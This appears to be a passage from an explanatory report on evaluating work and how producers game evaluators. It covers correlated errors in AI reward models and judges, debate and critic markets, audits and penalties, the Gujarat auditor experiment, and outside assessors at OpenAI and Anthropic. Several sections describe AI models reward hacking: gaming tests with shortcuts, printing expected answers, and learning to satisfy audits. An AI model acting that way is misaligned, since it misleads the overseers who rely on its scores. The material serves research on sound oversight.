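AI developers face the same problem when they train a model on a reward model's scores, because selecting too strongly for high scores eventually makes the answers worse. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues argued that ensembles effectively prevent the decline, based on experiments in which a program stood in for the human raters.

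Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and were less optimistic. They built ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, all five started from the same pretrained model (one trained on a large amount of general text) and differed only in how they later learned to score answers. In others, each was pretrained separately.

In one test, a reward model or an ensemble of them chose the best of many summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model judged the choice. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

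But some gaming survived in every ensemble. When the researchers trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became short and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. All five reward models scored these habits highly, so their average did too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the reward models' training data, into areas where the models all make the same errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, training settles on whatever behaviour their biased average scores highly.

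### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Those reward models were small and closely related, but models from competing companies also share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This agreement was higher for models from the same company, and also for pairs of accurate models from different companies.

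This also distorts an AI judge's ratings of other models. If the judge and the model it is judging arrive at the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of AI judges adds. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, then

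number of independent votes they are worth = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one pair. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

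*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These comparisons slightly understate the value of panels, because identifying the best judge requires knowing some of the right answers. A council that doesn't know them may still prefer a panel to a judge chosen at random.

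A vote also cannot select an answer that no panel member gave, so the share of questions on which every model fails limits how accurate any vote can be. Chen (2026) makes this point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Developers often compare models in pairs to decide whether to combine them. Chen proves that pairwise comparisons cannot determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, and that any two of them both miss 4%. Their misses look independent, but the share that all three miss could be anything from zero to 4%. On the maths problems, the estimate based on pairs was that all 67 models would fail together about 2% of the time, less than half the observed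 rate.

### Choosing an evaluator that differs

A common piece of advice is to pair models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two evaluators wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then

share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

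With two reviewers who each miss 20%, this comes to 4% + 16% × *r*. In the shared blind spot example, *r* is 0.44, which gives the 11.1% in the table.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models. They used probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity for signs of whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from the same family.

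Adding a more accurate reviewer can help more than adding a less correlated one. By the formula, if two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of flaws both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one of them with a reviewer who misses only 10% reduces that share to 6.3%.

Adding a reviewer who works in a completely different way can help more than adding a more accurate one who shares the existing reviewers' blind spot. Suppose the council already has two reviewers with the shared blind spot and adds a transport engineer, who misses 40% of flaws but whose misses are independent of theirs. The share of flaws that nobody catches falls from 11.1% to 4.4%. Adding a third reviewer like the first two, who alone misses only 20% of flaws, would lower it only to 10.1%.

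Human evaluators may provide some of this difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three leading companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so the exact figures may be out of date.

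### Averages, lowest scores and disagreement

The council must also decide what to do with several scores for the same report. It could average them, use only the lowest, or investigate when they disagree. The table gives three reviewers' scores for four imaginary reports.

| Report | Scores | Average | Lowest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ordinary | 72, 70, 68 | 70 | 68 | 4 |
| Sound, unusual | 92, 88, 42 | 74 | 42 | 50 |
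| Unsound, fools one reviewer | 98, 61, 60 | 73 | 60 | 38 |
| Unsound, fools all three | 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Averaging the scores lets one badly fooled reviewer lift an unsound report above a sound one. Taking the lowest score prevents that, but it also ranks an unusual report last if one reviewer did not understand it. Investigating reports whose scores differ widely would bring both the unsound report and the unusual one to the council's attention, but the council would have to examine them more closely. None of the three methods catches an unsound report that fools every reviewer.

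Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the last problem cannot be solved using the scores alone. If every reviewer overrates a report by 20 points, their scores match accurate scores for a report that is 20 points better. Only outside evidence about the report's quality can distinguish the two cases.

They also calculate how much a producer can exploit the errors that remain after averaging. Suppose a judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a producer submits the highest-scoring of 100 drafts. With one judge, the score can overstate the winner's quality by as much as 30 points on average. Five judges with independent errors reduce this limit to 14. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 24, and even a thousand would leave it above 21.

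How the judges' scores are combined seems to matter less than which judges are used. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging usually did as well as any other method. Taking the lowest score was generally worse, though it did slightly better in some tests of small models. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. For the 44 problems with at least one correct attempt, the average score selected a correct one 12 times, the lowest score 13 times, and the best single judge nine times. These differences are too small to favour any method, and the model that made the attempts was weak.

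Disagreement among evaluators is also an imperfect warning. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work that found it only weakly related to reward models' actual errors. But evaluators that agree with each other can still contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a tester can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

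In the tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were false. The method misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. The tram council could similarly ask its reviewers, on separate occasions, whether a source supports a claim and whether it supports the opposite.

### When producers choose the evaluator

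Using more evaluators can make published scores less reliable when producers can choose which scores to publish. This happens with credit ratings, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. An issuer can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish only the most favorable one.

Suppose that a bond deserves a score of 60, and that each agency's honest estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. With one agency, the published score is 60 on average. If the issuer picks the highest of three, the average is 67.5, and with ten agencies it is almost 70. The published ratings are biased upward even though every agency is honest and unbiased. If the bond were so complicated that the agencies' errors were 20 points instead of 10, the highest of three scores would average 75.

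Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this argument in a 2009 paper on ratings shopping. In their model, issuers have little reason to shop when assets are simple, because the agencies agree. When assets are complex enough for ratings to differ, competition between agencies makes the bias worse. Having investors pay for ratings would reduce the bias, but the market for ratings might then collapse.

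Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) added agencies that may inflate their ratings to win business. They found that competition can make the market less efficient because it makes shopping easier, and that inflation is more likely in booms and when more investors take ratings at face value. Investors who knew how many opinions an issuer had collected could discount the best one, much as readers of a leaderboard could if they knew that a company had tested 27 variants of its model. (Auditors whom the audited firm pays have a similar conflict of interest.)

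*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what could happen if an AI evaluator depended on money from the developers it scored. The simulation runs for 40 rounds and includes six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, investors and consumers. When the evaluator becomes a business, developers can pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score. Those that pay also learn something about how new tests award points.

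The researchers ran the simulation 30 times with fixed rules for the developers, investors and regulator, and twice with language models making their decisions. Selling access made the market more concentrated in the rule-based runs and less concentrated in the language-model runs, but neither effect is well established. The gap between the published scores and what consumers got widened slightly in both language-model runs. Two runs can suggest a direction at most, and a wider gap would be expected when developers can pay to keep their luckiest score. The simulation had only one evaluator, so it tests the effect of producers' money but not of competition between evaluators.

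The tram council can avoid much of this trouble by choosing and paying the reviewers itself and seeing every score. If the consultant chooses them, even excellent reviewers may mislead the council.

### Paying critics to find flaws

An ordinary reviewer earns the same fee whether or not he finds a flaw. The council could instead pay a critic for each flaw he can demonstrate. The critic then has a reason to look where the other reviewers don't, and the council only has to recognise flaws once he has pointed them out.

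In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this idea to supervise AI models that know more than their judges. In their scheme, called debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose weaknesses in the other's case. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with a debate between models that had read the story. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could settle a point by quoting the story, but points about future traffic would be harder to settle.

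Critics help when they point out flaws that the judge has missed but would recognise. They don't help if the judge can't follow the objection, or if the critic misses the same flaws as the producer. For example, two copies of one model may both know about the other city's parking charges, but neither can point out an error in something they both believe.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose paying for criticism through a market. A buyer's AI assistant inspects a piece of information before buying it, and can ask the market for other information that would help it decide. It can do the same for each new piece of information it is offered. If the consultant offers the council his half-truth about the successful tram line, somebody else can sell the council's assistant the fact about parking charges.

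The assistant must keep the information it buys at each step, because a fact that helps it judge one offer may also change the final decision. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a person can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes. One seller reports that legumes are toxic, and another reports that boiling removes the toxin. If the person uses the second fact only to judge the first seller's offer and then forgets it, he will eat rice, although boiled legumes would be healthier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a perfectly rational buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer would prefer their market to any other that also bases decisions only on information the buyer has bought. They have built working software for the market but report no trial with real buyers.

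For training AI models, they propose a variant in which copies of a model speak in turn. Each copy is rewarded for how much its contribution improved the decision, judged by the evaluator's view after hearing everyone. The table applies this to the earlier tram example, in which the half-truth raised the council's estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 and hearing about the parking charges lowered it to 0.2.

| What happens | The first copy earns | The second copy earns |
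|---|---|---|
| The first tells the half-truth and nobody corrects it | 0.31 | 0 |
| The first tells the half-truth and the second mentions parking | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| The first tells the council both facts | 0.04 | 0 |

The second copy gains by correcting the half-truth, so the first does better to give the council all the information at once. In the model's equilibrium, the later copies add nothing, because the threat of correction is enough to make the first disclose everything. The number of speakers has to be open-ended. If it were fixed, the copies could coordinate on contributions that raised their total reward, since no later copy could expose them.

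Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that the scheme can suppress the truth when defending it costs too much. Suppose the tram line is the better choice and would be worth 1 to the council. A rival can cheaply raise a plausible objection, but answering it would take a survey that costs 100, so nobody will pay for it. The first speaker foresees this and doesn't recommend the tram. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the council's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but have not done so. They also assume that the evaluator draws the correct conclusion from every fact, whereas a real council that failed to see why parking charges mattered would pay nothing to hear about them.

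### Is fooling an evaluator easier than doing good work?

Critics are most useful if they can make honest work the easiest way to a high score. AI safety researchers disagree about whether critics can do this, especially when an AI model does research that people struggle to judge.

One side argues that, of all the possible ten-page research proposals that would convince a reviewer, the wrong ones should vastly outnumber the right ones, because being right is a demanding extra condition. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals looked promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those were correct, a promising one picked at random would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being correct, and selecting more carefully for how promising a proposal looks would not improve those odds.

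The other side replies that nobody picks proposals at random. The same count would apply to human authors, however skilled, yet convincing papers by good researchers are often right. It is better to compare how much effort each route takes. Suppose a consultant needs 40 hours to write a sound report and one hour to write an unsound but plausible one. If a quick review passes one unsound report in five, he needs five hours on average to get one through. If a long review with informed critics passes one in a hundred, he needs 100 hours on average and would do better to write a sound report. With these figures, honest work takes less time once the reviewers pass fewer than one unsound report in 40.

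Some researchers expect roughly this. They agree that fooling people is easier when the evaluation is short, but think that good work soon becomes easier than fooling them when evaluators have plenty of time and well-informed critics, depending on the type of work. Their case is weaker if the critics share a blind spot. If 10% of shortcuts fall in it, the consultant needs about ten attempts to find one that does, and every unsound report after that takes him an hour. Long reviews then protect the council only if the critics can detect shortcuts in the blind spot or the council keeps bringing in new critics.

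Cryptography offers some support to both sides. A cryptographer can usually recognise an attack on a cipher more easily than she can invent one, so critics are valuable. But people have often trusted ciphers that turned out to be weak, and nobody has proved that even AES, a widely used standard, is secure. Learning which attacks to look for took decades of research, probably far more work than designing AES. Experts who can now judge a new cipher quickly rely on that research, and a field without such a history may have no informed critics to hire.

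The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on using AI to do safety research, argues that the answer depends on how people can check the work. He is optimistic about work that experiments or formal proofs can test, because science has a good record of evaluating it. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about the arguments, often without agreeing. He suggests using AI for the testable research first, partly to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. The tram report contains both kinds of work. The council can have someone check the arithmetic and eventually compare the forecast with real traffic, but it has to use judgement to decide whether the other city is similar enough to learn from.

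Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. People rely on both. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has some reason to believe the colleague was trying to get the right answer, so she doesn't check it as if it were meant to fool her. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI model, particularly one trained to get high scores, so evaluators have to check its work more strictly.

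## When do audits deter gaming?

Few evaluators can check every piece of work strictly, because strict checks take more resources than quick ones. An audit is a deeper check of some of the work, with a penalty if it finds gaming. It can also improve the work it doesn't check, as long as producers don't know which pieces the auditor will choose.

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a gamble, in which an offender compares what he stands to gain with the punishment and the chance of getting caught. If he doesn't mind risk, only the product of the last two matters:

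expected penalty = chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose that reading the sources for a tram report takes $5,000 worth of a consultant's time, and padding the bibliography instead takes $500 worth. Padding saves him $4,500. If getting caught would cost him his $30,000 fee, a 15% chance of being caught cancels the saving. The council can therefore pay someone to open the sources of only 15 reports in every 100. At $4,000 per audit, that averages $600 per report.

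The council would have to change its rules before audits could deter padding, because padding didn't break any of them. It could make consultants sign a statement that they have read everything they cite. An auditor could then test the statement by asking a consultant what a particular source found.

### When faking costs more than improving

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, apply Becker's reasoning to scoring rules. In a version of their main example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they report. One applicant is a point short of a loan that would be worth 1 to him. He can gain the point honestly, by earning the credential or raising his income, or he can fake his income or assets. If the lender catches him faking, he loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1, which leaves him 2 worse off than if he had gone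 undetected.

| Way to gain the point | Cost without audits | Cost at 5% detection | Cost at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At a 5% detection rate, the expected penalty adds only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the cost of faking, so he fakes his assets. At 40% it adds 0.8, and he earns the credential. Faking assets stops being worthwhile at the detection rate *p* where

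0.2 + 2*p* = 0.6

which gives 20%. For income, 0.3 + 2*p* = 0.6 gives 15%. The cheaper fake needs more checking because it saves him more.

The lender has to reach both thresholds. If it detects 20% of faked assets but only 10% of faked incomes, the applicant will fake his income instead, which costs him 0.5. Deterring him takes 35 percentage points of detection in total, so a lender with the budget for only 30 cannot do it, however it divides them. When many applicants each have different ways to cheat, a lender with a fixed budget has to choose which combinations to prevent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that no known fast method can find the best choice in every case.

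Some applicants cannot afford to qualify honestly. They would otherwise give up, so faking is worthwhile for them until it costs as much as the loan is worth. For these applicants, the audit thresholds rise to 40% for assets and 35% for income. A lender that reaches those thresholds drives them away without making them better borrowers.

Applicants also differ in how much they would lose if caught. One who could earn the credential, but would lose only 1 if caught, will fake his assets unless the detection rate is at least 40%. If there are few applicants like him, the expense of doubling the audits to stop them may exceed the harm they do. Some gaming can therefore persist even under the best audit policy.

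### Keeping a measure that people can fake

Without audits, a lender can protect itself from false asset reports only by giving them less weight, as Frankel and Kartik advise for any manipulable measure, or by ignoring them. Either way, it loses information about applicants who really have savings.

Suppose 1,000 people want loans. Of these, 400 are sound borrowers whose assets are at the top of the lender's scale. The other 600 are unsound, with no assets and no honest way to get any, but they can fake the top figure at a cost of 0.2. Without audits, all 1,000 report the top figure and the lender learns nothing from the reports. If audits catch 40% of fakers, the 600 have nothing to gain by faking, and the lender can tell the two groups apart perfectly by their reported assets.

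Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that audits are especially valuable for measures like this one, which predict quality well, are easy to fake and have a maximum. If the scale had no maximum, the lender could set the threshold so high that only people already near it would find it worth reaching. And if assets predicted little about repayment, the lender would gain little by auditing them.

Auditors also make mistakes. The next table assumes that an inspection always exposes a fake, but that the lender also wrongly accuses one in ten of the honest applicants inspected and refuses them the loan. It also assumes that the lender accepts everyone else who reports the top figure.

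| Share of applicants inspected | Sound borrowers who get a loan | Unsound borrowers who get a loan | Honest applicants wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| 20% | 392 | 480 | 8 |
| 40% | 384 | 0 | 16 |
| 80% | 368 | 0 | 32 |

Once the lender inspects 40% of applicants, all the fakers are deterred, so further inspections only harm honest borrowers. Severe penalties can even drive them away. If the penalty for getting caught were 20 instead of 2, inspecting 4% of applicants would deter the fakers, but inspecting more than half would leave honest borrowers better off not applying.

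### More checks or harsher penalties?

By Becker's rule, a 40% chance of losing 2 deters gaming as much as a 10% chance of losing 8. But inspections cost the lender money, and harsh penalties fall partly on people who did nothing wrong, so the two policies are not equally good.

Each policy in the table below is just enough to deter the 600 unsound borrowers. An inspection costs the lender 0.1, and refusing a sound borrower costs it 1. The harm to a wrongly accused person is half the square of the cost of getting caught, so doubling that cost quadruples the harm.

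| Cost of getting caught | Share inspected | People wrongly accused | Cost to the lender | Harm to the wrongly accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 2 | 40% | 16 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 20% | 8 | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| 8 | 10% | 4 | 8 | 128 | 136 |

A lender that ignores the harm to innocent people will choose the last row, or a harsher penalty if the law allows one. Society does best with the second row. In this version of the model, the best penalty for society doesn't depend on how much people gain by faking, so if that gain rises, society should inspect more and leave the penalty alone. A lender that had to compensate everyone it wrongly accused would come closer to society's choice, because it would bear the total cost.

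These results assume that people know the detection rate and calculate sensibly. The basic model also leaves out the possibility that a large lie may be easier to detect than a small one. When Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add this to the model, some applicants spread small lies over several measures.

### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

For years the Indian state of Gujarat combined severe penalties with very few checks. From 1996, factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to submit an environmental audit every year. The state could close a plant that broke the limits or cut off its water and electricity, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose their licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the reports. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably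 not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They chose about half of 473 plants at random and changed the audits there in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
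- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

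Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the other plants, without telling the auditors there. Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a plant that seemed very clean would have attracted attention. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

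Auditors in the new scheme seem to have reported more truthfully because of their incentives, not because they were more honest people. Many firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants in the scheme than at their other plants.

Plants in the scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants cut pollution most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More accurate reports made those penalties more likely, although the law had not changed.

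The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the scheme got them all. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes supported one another. An auditor who has to please a plant to be rehired gains from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally checks his readings. If nobody checks them, higher pay won't stop him from taking a bribe. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus improved reports further in the second year, but that evidence does not come from random assignment.

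Plants in both groups still knew when their auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls specially for the visit, much as Volkswagen's cars did for laboratory tests. The experiment also covered only two regions of one state over two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere.

### Harm can move to where auditors look least

A producer who knows what an audit covers can neglect everything else. If the tram council's auditor checks only the sources, a consultant may read them carefully and still guess at the traffic forecast.

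*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem for audits of AI systems that use personal data. To protect the people in the data, an auditor might see only statistics with random noise added, a method known as differential privacy. The auditor must decide how to divide a limited amount of accuracy among the statistics, and how to divide limited staff to follow them up. The developer knows both decisions and works hardest to reduce the harms that the audit is most likely to reveal.

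In the paper's worked example, an AI system causes three harms of equal size, but one matters three times as much to society as each of the others. The auditor can give equal attention to all three or concentrate on the most serious one.

| Auditor's policy | Developer's effort on the serious harm | Effort on each lesser harm | Serious harm remaining | Each lesser harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
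| Equal attention | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mostly on the serious harm | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

When the auditor concentrates on the serious harm, the developer more than doubles its effort there and almost abandons the other two. If the serious harm counts three times as much as each of the others, total harm falls from 4.19 to 3.97, about 5%. If all three count equally, it rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. Concentrating on the serious harm is therefore better only if the auditor is right about which harm matters most. Burnat and Davidson report a larger improvement of about 17%, but their measure also gives less weight to harms the auditor can see better.

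The proof that a strategic developer makes things worse covers only a case with two equal harms, under certain conditions, and the recommended policy has been tested only in simulations. It is not yet known whether real AI developers respond to audits this way, although the New York surgeons who avoided patients with poorly recorded illnesses did something similar. An auditor can limit the problem by giving every important harm some chance of inspection, as evaluators do when they choose test tasks at random.

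### Paying auditors to stay alert

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how paying auditors a bounty for every violation they find can fail to make them look harder in a market for AI audits. In the paper's model, an auditor chooses between good methods, which catch 60% of unsafe companies, and poor methods, which catch none. Choosing good methods leaves the auditor 1 unit worse off. AI companies can tell good auditors from bad, but the government cannot. In the cases of most interest, companies behave safely only if their auditor is good.

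Suppose the government pays an auditor a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company he catches, and good auditing methods cost him an extra 1. A good auditor makes companies behave, so he catches nobody and loses the 1. A bad auditor also catches nobody, but he has no extra cost. Auditors therefore keep using bad methods, and companies stay unsafe. A larger bounty would not help, because a good auditor would still have no violations to report.

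Bova et al. recommend paying auditors in advance and taking the money back if an auditor misses a violation that comes to light later.

| Payment scheme | Good auditor, companies behave safely | Poor auditor, companies behave unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 for each violation caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment of 1.2, returned after a missed violation | 0.2 | 0 |

The second scheme rewards an auditor for deterring violations, even when there are none to find. It has to start in a market where companies already respond to good auditors. If companies were unsafe whatever the auditor did, a good auditor would lose money under either scheme at these prices. In the simulations, many auditors become good but some do not, and where the risks of AI are low, the scheme can slow companies down for little benefit. The government also needs its own way to discover what auditors missed. In Gujarat,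 the repeated readings revealed what auditors had missed, and an accurate auditor could earn the bonus at a clean plant as well as a dirty one.

The critic the tram council pays per flaw would have a similar problem. Once consultants learned how good he was, they would leave him few flaws to find, and he might look for other work. The council could keep him by adding a fixed fee.

### What replaces a penalty for an AI model?

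An AI model has no fee or licence to lose, but its developer can penalise it with a lower score during training. In the earlier example of a model that learned to print expected answers, shortcuts passed the tests 90% of the time and honest attempts 60%. If the developer audits half of the passes and discards any shortcuts it finds, only 45% of shortcuts count as successes. The odds of a shortcut then fall by a quarter in each round of training instead of rising by half.

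Auditing a third of the passes would be just enough to stop shortcuts from becoming more common. If the developer instead scored a detected shortcut −2 and an undetected one 1, auditing one pass in nine would give shortcuts and honest work the same average score. Becker's rule does not require the model to be averse to the penalty here, because training favours whatever scores better on average.

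Audits only work on shortcuts that the auditor can recognise. A shortcut the auditor can't recognise still passes 90% of the time and becomes more common, as before. An audit that affects training is in effect part of the grader, so the model can learn to satisfy it too. Developers can keep some audits out of training and use them only to measure what the other audits missed.

After training, a low score no longer changes the model. An evaluator can still cancel any result that involved cheating, as Kouremetis did with the hacking tasks. This protects people who rely on the score, whether or not the model reacts. The developer or user can also replace the model or restrict what it can access.

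Cancelling a result is a weaker deterrent than a penalty, even for a producer that cares about its score. In the lending example, if an applicant who was caught lost only the loan, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would double to 40% for assets and 30% for income. Evaluators of AI models may therefore need to inspect more often, and without the model recognising the inspections. The developer, unlike the model, has money and a reputation to lose, so outside auditors can try to deter it from releasing an unsafe model or overstating a model's safety.

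### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge. Under the arrangements announced that autumn, the companies still had much more influence over their assessors than the plants in the Gujarat experiment had over theirs.

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four assessors it named in November are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Staff at the nonprofit laboratory will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

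| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | OpenAI's pilot with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | OpenAI and Transluce agree, and OpenAI approves the staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Nobody pays a fee, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Who repeats the auditor's checks? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The published terms name nobody |
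| Who sees the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public, after redactions, and a board committee in full |

Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor can also depend on a company for access. OpenAI decides whether to grant each of Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot, and the two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they have not settled. An assessor that hopes to return has some reason not to offend the company. Nothing suggests that Transluce has given in to such pressure, and it plans to publish which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

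The terms also keep some findings from the public. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI can ask it to redact other confidential information, though Transluce can say if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Customers and rival researchers will not see the full report, but it will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management and can also hear disputes.

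*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. For other findings, it could weaken the deterrent, because a company that can fix each fault before anyone hears of it has less reason to prevent faults. Reporting the original fault along with the fix would preserve more of that incentive.

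Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but considers the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI allowed the investigations voluntarily.

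Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous. In October the company began giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic supplies the team's six members with equipment and office space. It can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

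Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this kind of independence is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also objects that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic published its terms a month after he wrote, but they do not remove these objections.

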